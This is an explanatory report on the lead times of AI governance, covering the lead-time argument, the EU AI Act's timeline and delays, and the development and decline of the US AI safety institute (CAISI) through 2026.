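# How long AI legislation, regulators and safety institutions take to build

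## The claim that AI governance must start early

AI governance consists of the laws, technical standards and public bodies that governments use to try to limit the harm AI can do. These take time to build because a parliament has to agree on a law, engineers have to work out what the law requires of a particular product, and a ministry has to find people who understand the technology well enough to check that the product complies. The lead time of a law or an institution is the number of months between the decision or proposal to build it and when it works.

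Meanwhile, AI keeps improving, and some researchers expect models that could do serious damage. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), a group of them listed the capabilities they feared most, including hacking, persuading people on a large scale, and making pandemic pathogens widely accessible. According to the lead-time argument, work on governance must begin before dangerous AI capabilities exist, because governance takes years to build and AI is advancing quickly.

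### The argument step by step

1. Working governance of AI takes L months to build, counting from the decision to build it.
2. AI systems with dangerous capabilities may arrive in T months, counting from today.
3. A government that waits w months before it starts will have working governance at month w + L.
4. That is soon enough only if w + L is no greater than T, so the longest safe wait is T − L months.
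5. If L exceeds T, the longest safe wait is less than zero. A government that starts today will be late, and each month of waiting makes it a month later.

Suppose L, the time it takes to build working governance, is 36 months. If dangerous capabilities are 60 months away, a government can wait 24 months before starting and still finish in time. If they are 24 months away, it will be 12 months late even if it starts today. A government that waits until the capabilities appear, at month T, will finish at month T + L and go without working governance for the full 36 months, whatever T is. L therefore matters even to someone who has no opinion about when dangerous AI will arrive.

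T is a forecast, so more careful versions of the argument use a range of probabilities rather than a single date. L is easier to measure because governments have already built AI laws and institutes, and the dates are known. The result still depends on what "working" means, since a law can be passed long before anyone has to obey it, and an institute can have a name and a director before it can test models.

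The steps rely on the assumptions that whatever a government builds in advance will suit the danger that arrives, and that L stays roughly the same in an emergency, when ministers might push through in weeks what normally takes them years.

### The pacing problem

Legal scholars were worrying that law moves too slowly for technology well before ChatGPT. They call this the pacing problem, which the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021) defines as technology affecting society too quickly for governments to protect people through laws and regulations. Gary Marchant and two fellow editors put the phrase in the subtitle of a book in 2011. Larry Downes had written in 2009 that technology changes exponentially while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally. The bioethicist Wendell Wallach, quoted on the blog Technology Liberation Front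 (2018), thinks there has always been a pacing problem but worries that technology has sped up.

Procedure is part of the explanation. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026), an American agency making even a routine rule conducts cost-benefit studies and other assessments, goes through executive review, takes public comment, and prepares for the lawsuits that will probably follow. Scholars call the resulting rigidity ossification. By the time the rule arrives, the technology it addresses may have changed. Statutes also become outdated. Congress tried to write the Copyright Act of 1976 in terms that favoured no particular technology, but home video recorders and digital streaming still produced disputes that nobody had foreseen. Congress wrote the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in the 1980s to target hackers, and the Supreme Court first ruled on its meaning in 2021. By then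 the government was defending a reading under which using a false name on Facebook could be a crime.

The gap in speed between technology and legislation is unusually wide for AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. It gives the example of governance schemes that decide which models need extra precautions by the amount of computing power used to train them. Developers have since learned to make a model more capable by letting it use more computing power after training, while it works on an answer. A threshold on training may therefore miss some models that it should catch.

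Besides the problem of speed, governments face the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in 1980. Early in a technology's life, governments can still steer it but cannot tell what its effects will be. Once the effects are clear, people and firms depend on the technology and changing it is expensive. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) discusses this dilemma alongside the pacing problem. Bengio and colleagues call the AI version an "evidence dilemma", in which a government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

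The pacing problem and the lead-time argument are easily confused. The pacing problem is a comparison between the speed of technological change and the speed of lawmaking, without a deadline or a recommendation. Someone who accepts it might want governments to start earlier, use something quicker than law, or rely on existing law for new technology. The lead-time argument adds the deadline, T, and its supporters want governments to start earlier.

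### Who uses the argument and who doubts it

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* supports starting early, saying that work on risk must be proactive and that it was unclear whether governments could quickly build the expertise to evaluate AI models. Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, gave a looser version of the argument in the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), promising that Britain would not wait to react to the effects of AI. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026) extends similar reasoning to robots and other AI with a physical body, arguing that slow institutions cannot detect and contain job losses or safety risks before these become entrenched. Legal researchers use the argument too. Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* (2026) rests its case on four premises, one of which is that government capacity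 takes years to build.

Critics dispute different parts of this claim. Dickinson agrees that lawmaking is slow but concludes that legislators should mostly hold back, because the general law on harm, fraud and contract already covers new technology and hasty special statutes cause damage themselves. Advocates of soft law, such as guidelines, codes of conduct and private standards that no court enforces directly, would in effect shorten L by using tools that take less time to make. Others, such as Leicht (2024) in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, criticise early binding rules but favour early institutions. Libertarian writers want "permissionless innovation", in which government enforces existing laws and helps industry to regulate itself.

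The most direct doubt concerns T. People who think AI capabilities are overstated see no hurry, because they expect dangerous systems to come in the very distant future or never. Bullock (2026) says he will not try to convince readers who are certain that predictions of such systems are hype.

### The EU AI Act and the AI safety institutes

The European Commission describes the EU AI Act as the first comprehensive legal framework on AI anywhere. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, according to the European Parliament's *EU AI Act* explainer, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans nine practices, such as social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet. It puts strict duties on high-risk systems, meaning AI used in listed sensitive areas such as recruitment, or built into regulated products such as lifts and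 toys. People must be able to tell when they are dealing with a chatbot. Most other AI software, such as spam filters, faces no new rules. Separate duties cover general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which can perform many different tasks. The AI Office, a body within the Commission, supervises these models and can demand documents, evaluate a model, require changes and issue fines. Although the Act is in force, people must obey each part only from its own application date. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025 and the general-purpose rules since August 2025, while the AI Office's enforcement powers date from August 2026. A 2026 amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for the sensitive areas and August 2028 for the products.

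An AI safety institute is a government body that studies and tests advanced AI models, usually without any power to regulate them. Britain and the United States both announced one in November 2023. The UK government asked its institute to evaluate advanced systems, do basic research on safety, and pass information between companies, governments and the public. The institute would not be a regulator, declare any system "safe" or bear responsibility for decisions to release one. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, a brief from the think tank IAPS, finds that the British, American and Japanese bodies share these features and that safety evaluations are central to the work of all three. Much of the interest in these institutes concerns pre-deployment testing, in which an outside body examines a model before its developer releases it. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory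 enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group, found that such testing in Britain still relies on companies to cooperate voluntarily. Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute in early 2025. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) counts ten members in the international network of such bodies: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have since set up institutes, according to a commentary from the think tank CEPA. The EU's AI Office is unusual among these bodies because it has legal powers.

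### The stages that make up the total

L is a sum of several kinds of work, and different people do each of them.

1. Passing a law. Someone proposes a text, legislators negotiate and adopt it, and it enters into force. The application dates often come later.
2. Writing standards. The AI Act requires "a high level of robustness, cybersecurity and accuracy" from high-risk systems, and engineers need a standard to turn that phrase into procedures and measurements. In the EU, a firm that follows a harmonised standard enjoys a presumption of compliance once the EU's Official Journal has cited it.
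3. Founding a body. It needs a mandate, a budget and somebody in charge.
4. Hiring. Governments want specialists whom AI companies also want, and the companies pay more.
5. Building tests. Staff need methods for finding out what a model can do, computers to run the tests on, and access to the models themselves.
6. Enforcing. A regulator asks for documents, investigates, orders changes and, if it comes to that, imposes a penalty.

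Not every country goes through all six stages. The British institute was founded, hired staff and built tests without any regulatory powers, so the first, second and last stages do not apply to it. Even where all six are necessary, the total time is shorter than the sum of the stages because some can run at the same time. The table gives made-up durations for an imaginary country that wants to enforce its first AI law.

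| Stage | Months | What must come first |
|---|---|---|
| Passing a law | 36 | nothing |
| Writing standards | 24 | the law |
| Founding a body | 6 | nothing |
| Hiring | 12 | the body |
| Building tests | 12 | the staff |
| Enforcing (first case) | 12 | the standards and the tests |

The country needs at least 72 months to finish its first enforcement case, although the steps add up to 102, because some of them can run at the same time. The law and then the standards take 60 months. Founding, hiring and test-building take 30 months in sequence and can start on the same day as work on the law. Enforcement takes the remaining 12 months and cannot start until both sequences are finished. Planners call the sequence that sets this minimum the critical path, which here is the law, the standards and the first case.

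The first case would end sooner only if the steps holding it up took less time. If the country halved its hiring time, its testers would be ready at month 24 instead of month 30, but the case would still end at month 72. If the standards took 12 months less, the case would end 12 months sooner.

The order of the work can also change the critical path. Suppose only the law can create the new body, as may be the case for a regulator. Founding, hiring and test-building then start at month 36 and end at month 66, six months after the standards are ready. Slow hiring now delays the first case, which ends at month 78. In practice, the stages can overlap. Engineers can begin a standard from a draft law, though they may have to redo work if legislators change the text, and an institute can run its first tests with half its staff.

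Something like the first version happened with the AI Act's high-risk rules. Technical standards were a major difficulty and helped cause the postponement, according to *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a note by the law firm Orrick. The European Commission similarly explains the new dates by saying that the rules should apply once companies have support such as standards. The general-purpose rules, by contrast, applied from 2 August 2025 without waiting for a harmonised standard. Independent experts had drawn up a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025.

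## When a new institution counts as operational

How long the United States took to build an AI safety institute depends on what counts as built. The Biden administration announced the institute in November 2023. It had a director after three months (February 2024), agreements giving it access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic after nine (August 2024), and a first joint pre-deployment test with its British counterpart after twelve (November 2024). After 36 months, it still had no act of Congress behind it. Each of these is a fair measurement of L, the time it takes to build working governance, but a government that planned around the shortest would start much later than one that planned around the longest.

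L also depends on the start date. Officials rarely publish the date they decided to build an institution, so researchers tend to count from the announcement, which leaves out any months of private planning. Counting from a later point, such as the first funding, shortens L further. Congress first set aside money for the institute in March 2024, five months before the agreements with the two companies.

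### A ladder of milestones

One way to deal with this is to record several dates for each institution. The ten milestones below run roughly from easiest to hardest, and an outsider can usually check each one.

1. Announced: a minister or president promises in public that the body will exist.
2. Legal basis: a statute or other formal legal act creates the body.
3. Leader appointed: a permanent head starts work.
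4. Budget: a legislature or ministry sets aside money for the body by name.
5. First technical staff: someone who can evaluate an AI model works there.
6. Access to models: a developer agrees, or has a legal duty, to let the body examine a model.
7. First output: the body delivers a test result, guideline or report.
8. Binding powers: the body can lawfully demand documents, order changes or impose fines.
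9. First use of powers: it sends a formal demand or opens an investigation.
10. First binding decision: it orders a company to do something, or fines it.

An institution is operational when it can do the task its government created it for, so the rung it must reach depends on that task. A testing institute is operational at around the sixth or seventh rung and may never go higher, because it isn't meant to regulate. A regulator must reach at least the eighth. The EU's AI Office, for example, had no power to enforce the rules during its first 12 months of supervising general-purpose AI models.

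People can reasonably disagree about whether a regulator works before it has used its powers. Companies often comply with a rule because they expect a penalty, so the powers can do some good from the first day. But after a year or two without a case, companies may conclude that no penalty is coming. It is therefore worth giving both the date a regulator's powers began and the date of its first decision.

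### Initial and full capability

The armed forces have a similar problem with new weapons and units, and deal with it by using two dates. In American usage, a new system reaches initial operating capability when some of the units due to receive it have it and can use and maintain it, and full operating capability when all of them do.

The US defence secretary ordered the creation of Cyber Command in June 2009. It reached initial capability in May 2010, after 11 months, and full capability that October, after 16 months. But the October milestone applied only to its headquarters. The 133 teams that carry out its operations, which the Pentagon planned later, did not all reach full capability until May 2018.

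For the American AI institute, the joint test of November 2024 is a reasonable date for initial capability. Full capability is harder to date because it requires a target, such as testing every leading American model before release. The usefulness of the military method depends on that target, and an organisation that declares its own readiness has a reason to choose an easy one.

Civilian reorganisations can take years to settle after the new body opens. The Department of Homeland Security opened in March 2003, about three months after President Bush signed the law creating it. That year the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, warned that large organisations often need at least five to seven years to complete such a change. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, has estimated that setting up a new department in London costs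 about £15 million, plus up to £34 million in lost productivity while staff adjust.

Those figures come from organisations with thousands of employees, so they probably overstate the time a small testing centre needs. But staff at a small centre also have to adjust when their managers and mission change, and at the American centre both have changed several times.

### The American centre, rung by rung

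The centre began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by October 2026 was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It has always been part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards. The table gives times in calendar months from the announcement in November 2023.

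| Milestone | First reached | Months | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | November 2023 | 0 | Third name |
| Legal basis in statute | Not yet | More than 36 | Bill approved in committee |
| Leader appointed | February 2024 | 3 | Acting head only |
| Budget | March 2024 | 4 | $10 million a year |
| First technical staff | February or April 2024 | 3 or 5 | Some departures |
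| Access to models | August 2024 | 9 | Voluntary agreements |
| First output | July or November 2024 | 8 or 12 | No new published research |
| Binding powers, their first use, first binding decision | Never | None | Not planned |

The early stages went quickly because NIST already existed. It had a legal mandate, offices and a payroll, and the Commerce Department could open an institute inside it without asking Congress for a new law. A government that also had to create the parent agency would take longer.

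Some milestones have two dates because their definitions are open to argument. The institute's first chief technology officer, Elham Tabassi, took the post in February 2024 but came from NIST itself, while its best-known early recruit from outside, the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano, followed in April. The institute also produced output before it had access to models, publishing draft guidance on their misuse in July 2024, a month before it had agreements to examine any. If "output" means a test of an unreleased model, the date moves to November 2024, when the American and British institutes reported on a new version of Anthropic's Claude. They had done the testing before the model's release in October, so even November is a little late as the date they became able to do it.

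The legal basis is still missing after 36 months, so the time needed to establish it is a censored duration, with only a lower bound known. Leaving such cases out of an average would make institution building look faster than it is, because the slowest cases are the most likely to be unfinished.

### How the centre slipped back

The centre has lost some of what it had, although a table of first dates makes it appear to have been progressing since 2023.

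Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, a year after taking the job. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that the institute would be renamed CAISI. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) quotes him as wanting evaluations to "focus on demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, describes a shift in emphasis from safety towards standards and innovation. But it was still recognisably the same body, as it stayed within NIST and went on evaluating models. MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, treats it as having survived the change of administration with a new name and mission statement.

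The leadership became less stable in 2026. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the centre got a new director in April, and the government fired him within days. Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science, took over the same month and resigned in July, in month 32. According to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026), a department official said everyone had understood the appointment to be interim. Commerce officials expected to name a successor within weeks. In early November, more than three months later, the director of NIST was still running the centre as well as NIST.

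The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and ABC News reports that Congress began asking why in August 2026. The halt was fairly recent at that point, since the centre had published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. In late November the centre's page on the NIST website still featured that assessment, which carried the old name, CAISI.

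By then it was also unclear who ran the centre. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited two White House officials to help manage it. Two former government officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press in November that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politicians could now alter or suppress the centre's findings. Others think that being closer to the president could bring it more influence and money.

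The centre may still be able to test models. NIST still lists voluntary agreements with developers and evaluations of dangerous capabilities among its tasks, and Reuters describes it as having a role in the administration's framework for testing frontier systems before deployment. It may be testing more than before and sending the results only to officials. It may well be operational if its purpose is just to inform the government, but if its purpose includes telling the public and other researchers what it finds, it was operational only from 2024 until about the middle of 2026.

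The phrase "founded in 2023" leaves out all of this, and renaming institutions causes other errors. Dating CAISI from June 2025 would put its founding seven months after it tested its first unreleased model. Bennet writes that Fall took charge in April 2026, shortly after the AI Safety Institute was restructured, but the restructuring had happened ten months earlier.

The possibility of slipping back also complicates the lead-time argument. The simple condition for being ready in time, w + L ≤ T, assumes that an institution, once built, stays built. If it stays operational for only D months, the condition becomes:

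w + L ≤ T < w + L + D

Suppose an institute takes 12 months to build and works for 20 months before losing its leadership and staff. A government that starts today has a working institute from month 12 until month 32, so it is ready for a danger that arrives in month 24 but not for one in month 40. Starting sooner would not have helped with the later danger, because the institute would also have declined sooner. The government needed the institute to last longer, which means steady funding, competitive salaries and some protection from changes in political mood.

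### The bill to put the centre into law

A statute is the usual way to make an institution harder to dismantle, because abolishing a body that a statute requires normally takes another statute. The Commerce Department created the centre by its own decision and could in principle close it the same way. The idea of establishing the centre in statute predates its current troubles. According to MeriTalk, the present effort is based on recommendations from a bipartisan task force in the previous Congress, which ended in January 2025.

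Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had helped lead that task force, introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) in the House of Representatives on 18 June 2026, at least 17 months after the recommendations. The bill had Republican and Democratic co-sponsors. The House Science Committee approved it by 29 votes to 0 a week later, on 25 June.

The bill would give the centre a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The text that Obernolte brought to the committee, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), would give the commerce secretary 60 days from enactment to establish the centre and three months to appoint a director. The centre would have to publish a definition of the AI systems it covers within 180 days. These deadlines seem short partly because they start at the end of the legislative process, with a working centre already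 in place.

It would secure some rungs better than others. The government would have to maintain a centre and appoint a director, but the text gives the director no fixed term and no protection against dismissal, so the events of April 2026 could happen again. Publishing evaluations would be optional. The centre could not release information from a company without that company's consent, and no government body could use the information to regulate the company's related activities. The director would have no regulatory or enforcement authority, so the centre could not reach the top three rungs. The whole section would expire five years after enactment.

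The centre's funding is also unsettled. The bill authorises $20 million a year, compared with at most $10 million that Congress provided for 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). An authorisation only sets out what Congress may spend, and a separate appropriation has to supply the money. Obernolte called $20 million insufficient and proposed $100 million. He also proposed lifting a limit of 15 on the specialists the centre could hire under special pay rules. He withdrew both amendments, saying that the right numbers were not yet clear and that lawmakers would have a better idea once the bill was ready for the full House. The Associated Press puts the centre's current budget at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's.

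*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Obernolte has a second possible route, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a much larger draft law he wrote with the Democrat Lori Trahan that also contains a section on the centre. That draft would also override many state AI laws, so the centre's legal basis would depend on the outcome of a far more contentious debate. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said after the June vote that she hoped the House would take up the committee's bills before the current Congress ends, on 3 January 2027. Bills not enacted by then lapse and have to start again.

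## The EU AI Act, from proposal to application

The EU AI Act entered into force 39 months after the European Commission proposed it, and the last of its main rules will not apply until 87 months after the proposal. The EU's institutions spent most of the first 39 months settling their own positions. The remaining 48 months are for companies, standards writers and national governments to prepare. The EU extended this period in 2026 because preparations were behind schedule.

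The table counts complete months from the proposal on 21 April 2021. "Stand-alone" high-risk systems are those in the Act's listed sensitive areas.

| Step | Date | Months since proposal |
|---|---|---|
| National governments agree a position | 6 December 2022 | 19 |
| Parliament agrees a position | 14 June 2023 | 25 |
| Political agreement | 8 December 2023 | 31 |
| Signature | 13 June 2024 | 37 |
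| Entry into force | 1 August 2024 | 39 |
| First eight bans apply | 2 February 2025 | 45 |
| Duties for general-purpose models apply | 2 August 2025 | 51 |
| Enforcement powers over those models begin | 2 August 2026 | 63 |
| Stand-alone high-risk rules apply | 2 December 2027 | 79 (originally 63) |
| High-risk rules for products apply | 2 August 2028 | 87 (originally 75) |

Some systems have longer to comply. Developers of general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027, according to *The AI Act*, a guide from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk. High-risk systems already on sale when their rules start to apply are exempt until the maker significantly changes the design. For systems meant for public authorities, that exemption ends on 2 August 2030 (month 111), a date Orrick also gives.

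### Preparation, 2018 to 2021

The Commission published an AI strategy in April 2018 and appointed a group of 52 outside experts that June. The group wrote voluntary ethics guidelines, which came out in April 2019. Ursula von der Leyen made the first commitment to an AI law in July 2019. As a candidate for Commission president, she promised to propose legislation within her first 100 days in office.

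She produced a white paper setting out options in February 2020, within the 100 days. More than 1,200 people and organisations responded to the consultation on it. The Commission then assessed the likely costs and effects of several kinds of law, and published its bill 14 months after the white paper.

These three years make the choice of start date important. The Act entered into force 39 months after the proposal, 60 months after von der Leyen's promise, and 75 months after the strategy. There is a good case for treating the promise as the decision that starts the lead time. The proposal is a more convenient starting point because every EU law has one and its date is never in doubt.

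### From bill to law

The elected European Parliament and the Council, where ministers from the 27 national governments sit, must both agree to a law of this kind. Each works out its own position on the Commission's text. Their negotiators then meet, with the Commission present, in closed sessions called trilogues.

The Council took 19 months to agree on its position. Officials argued about how widely to define AI and how much freedom to leave the police and security services. Parliament took 25 months. Its committees spent more than seven of those months disputing which should be in charge, until the leadership put two of them in charge jointly. Members then tabled over 3,000 amendments, and they remained divided over police use of live facial recognition in public places until the final vote.

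The trilogues were quicker, lasting just under six months and ending in December 2023 with a three-day session.

After the political argument was over, the Act took almost eight more months to enter into force. Lawyers checked the text and translators put it into the EU's 24 official languages. Parliament voted in March 2024 and ministers in May, and the EU published the Act in July. Because this stage takes months, negotiators had to finish well before the European elections in June 2024. Table.Media's *Emergency procedure to ensure adoption until the election* reported that January that negotiators on 102 pending laws had until 9 February, to leave time for translation and legal editing before Parliament's last session in late April. The AI Act's negotiators had finished two months before that deadline. If they had missed it, a new Parliament would have inherited the bill, probably with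 new people in charge of it.

### How ChatGPT changed the text

The 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose AI models. It sorted AI by intended use, so software for ranking job applicants was high-risk and a spam filter was not. A large language model can do both tasks and thousands of others, and its developer may not know which of them a customer will use it for.

Governments had noticed this gap before ChatGPT existed. Slovenia, which chaired the Council's meetings in late 2021, added a clause to its draft mainly to say that general-purpose AI systems were not covered in their own right. France, which took over as chair and led the talks the following spring, proposed some duties for the developers of these systems. The Council's final position kept that idea but left the Commission to work out later how the high-risk rules should apply to general-purpose AI. Ministers adopted the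 position on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

While Parliament was still writing its position, a product that the original bill was not designed for gained millions of users within a few months. Parliament added separate duties for what it called foundation models, and these became one of the hardest subjects in the trilogues. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the models themselves and suggested codes of conduct instead, partly out of concern for young European developers such as Mistral.

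The compromise has two tiers. Developers of general-purpose models generally have to document them, adopt a policy on copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since August 2026 the Commission has been able to restrict a model's access to the EU market and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

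The EU agreed these rules 12 months after the release of ChatGPT, began applying them after 32 months and gained the power to enforce them after 44. It would almost certainly have taken longer without a suitable bill already in progress. A new proposal would have needed its own consultation and impact assessment, and Parliament and the Council would then have had to form positions on it.

Both sides of the debate about legislating early can cite this episode. The EU was able to respond to large language models within a year because it had begun legislating in 2021, before it knew it would need to address them. But the original text was about other kinds of AI, and if Parliament had finished sooner, it might have passed a law with little or nothing on large language models. The early start helped because the bill was still open when the technology changed.

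The high-risk rules were the core of the Commission's 2021 bill, but they will be the last to apply, after the duties for general-purpose models, which took shape only in 2023. The high-risk rules depend on harmonised standards and on authorities in 27 countries, whereas the AI Office supervises general-purpose models on its own.

### How long EU laws usually take

The AI Act took 37 months from proposal to signature, which was slow by EU standards. Parliament and the Council completed 415 laws under the same procedure between 2019 and 2024. These took 20 months on average, according to the European Parliament's *Developments and trends in the ordinary legislative procedure*. The average was 24 months without the urgent procedures, which Parliament used mainly for Brexit, the pandemic and the war in Ukraine.

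The AI Act compares even less favourably with laws that took the same route. Parliament and the Council agreed on it at first reading, as they did on 86% of laws in the 2019–2024 parliamentary term. Excluding urgent cases, first-reading laws took 20 months on average. Laws that needed a second reading averaged 39 months, but nearly all of them were budget laws on which the 2019 election had interrupted work. The AI Act took almost as long without an election in the middle. The 2019–2024 Parliament was about as fast as the previous one. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2024) puts the average for first-reading laws, including urgent cases, at 17 months in that term and 18 in the one before.

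These averages make EU lawmaking look faster than it is, because they cover only the 415 proposals that became law. The Commission withdrew 43 others during the same five years. Some were still pending at the end, including a 2016 bill on coordinating social security between countries. Negotiators reached provisional deals on it in 2019 and 2021, but national governments rejected both.

The averages also cover only the time up to signature. The AI Act was signed in month 37, and its product rules will apply 50 months after that, so signature came less than halfway from proposal to application.

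### Late national authorities

Each member state had to name two kinds of authority by 2 August 2025, a year after the Act entered into force. Market surveillance authorities investigate AI systems on the market and can impose fines. Notifying authorities approve the independent bodies that assess certain high-risk systems before they go on sale. In each country, one market surveillance authority is also the single point of contact.

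Most governments missed the deadline. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, found that in March 2026, seven months after the deadline, the Commission's list had contact points for eight of the 27 countries. A version of that list in the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* marks three of the eight (Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain) as still awaiting a final national decision.

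The Future of Life Institute made a fuller count in June 2026 and found that nine countries had designated both kinds of authority. Another twelve had named one, had announced a choice or had a bill pending. The other six had designated neither: Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece.

The counts of eight and nine, taken three months apart, are not directly comparable, because the two lists measure different things and only five countries appear on both. The Commission's list omits Denmark, Finland, Hungary and Malta, which the institute considers finished. It includes Latvia, Luxembourg and Spain, where the institute found that at least one designation was still only a proposal. The Commission's list also seems out of date, since it describes Slovenia's choice as pending although the Slovenian law had been in force since November 2025. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?*,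 a mapping by the ADAPT Centre, an Irish research centre, puts only 6.6% of jurisdictions in its "pending or undefined" category, presumably because it accepts plans and provisional contact points that the stricter counts leave out.

Countries that name their authorities on time may still have gaps in supervision. Denmark passed a law before the deadline naming its digital agency and two other bodies as authorities under the Act. But when the Act's transparency rules, which include a requirement to label deepfakes, began to apply in August 2026, the Danish government had not decided who would supervise them, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026). The previous government had introduced a bill on supervision, but it lapsed when the country held an election in March. The chair of Denmark's Data Ethics Council complained that a citizen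 who found an unlabelled deepfake had no real way to report it. A business group also objected that companies cannot put off their own compliance until the next parliamentary year.

Denmark's trouble is common, because naming an authority often means passing another law. The German cabinet approved its bill in February 2026, six months after the EU deadline, and both chambers still had to vote on it. The Dutch government published a draft in April. Poland's lower house passed a bill in June that would create a new commission to do the work. Ireland avoided most of this by using a ministerial order to share the task among 15 existing bodies, and Hungary issued a government decree. The choice of legal method doesn't fully explain the delays, though. Spain set up a dedicated AI agency in 2023, before the EU had adopted the Act, but in June 2026 it still had only a draft law to name its notifying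 authority.

All 27 countries have listed the bodies that protect fundamental rights and may ask for documents about high-risk systems. This was a simpler task because most of those bodies already existed, so countries had to do little more than name them.

National authorities are supposed to enforce most of the first eight bans. In June 2026, sixteen months after these bans began to apply, six countries still had no designated authority, so the system for enforcing them there was not operational.

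The Commission can take a late government to court through an infringement procedure. It has used this procedure for similar failures outside AI. Agence Europe lists 18 countries that received formal letters for not appointing anyone to implement the Data Governance Act, an earlier law on data sharing. EDRi's *The European Commission and Member States must keep AI Act national implementation* (2025), an open letter signed by 31 civil society groups in September 2025, accused the Commission of encouraging governments as they missed their AI Act deadlines. Some governments wanted more time. In comments that the Council of the EU (2026) collected in February 2026, Ireland supported further discussion of a German idea to either extend the deadline or pause before any infringement cases.

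### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the stand-alone high-risk rules by 16 months and the product rules by 12. It gives two main reasons: standards and other guidance were late, and so were the national authorities. According to the regulation, applying the rules in August 2026 anyway would have raised costs too much to justify keeping the date.

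There was also a political reason for the delay. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation, based on more than 20 interviews, which found that fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation. Missing standards and authorities made the original date impractical, and these fears made a delay more attractive than a rush to fill the gaps.

The Commission proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025. Parliament and the Council both had positions by March 2026. Parliament approved the Omnibus on 16 June and the Council did so on 29 June (Council of the EU, 2026). It was signed on 8 July, was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July.

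That was six days before the high-risk rules would have started to apply. EU laws usually enter into force 20 days after publication, which would have been 13 August, too late to stop those rules from taking effect. The legislators shortened the wait to three days, citing urgency.

The Omnibus took seven months from proposal to signature. The same institutions took 37 months on the Act itself, about five times as long, and an average of 24 months on laws outside the urgent procedures. The Omnibus mostly adjusted a law whose basic design Parliament and the Council had already settled, so its speed doesn't show that the EU could build a new set of AI rules as quickly.

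The Omnibus, the EU's fastest piece of AI lawmaking, also had a deadline that favoured agreement. When talks on a new law drag on, the old situation continues, which suits anyone who dislikes the law. If the Omnibus talks had dragged on, companies would have faced high-risk rules without standards and, in many countries, without a regulator, which few negotiators wanted. The Omnibus also lengthened the lead time of the high-risk rules, and postponing a duty is easier than creating one because nobody has to build anything.

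The Omnibus also contains better evidence of speed, a ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The Commission had not proposed this ban. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the Council and Parliament each put a version into their positions in March 2026. Lewis Silkin (2026), another law firm, credits Parliament alone. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, about nine months after those positions, whereas the first eight bans took 45 months from proposal to application. This shows that the EU can create a binding AI rule in under a year when the rule is narrow, hardly anyone publicly defends what it bans, and legislators can add it to a bill with a close deadline, which in this case was August.

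Most of the bargaining was about dates and wording. Developers of systems that generate text, images or sound must mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. The Commission and the Council wanted to give systems already on the market six extra months to comply, Parliament wanted three, and they agreed on four.

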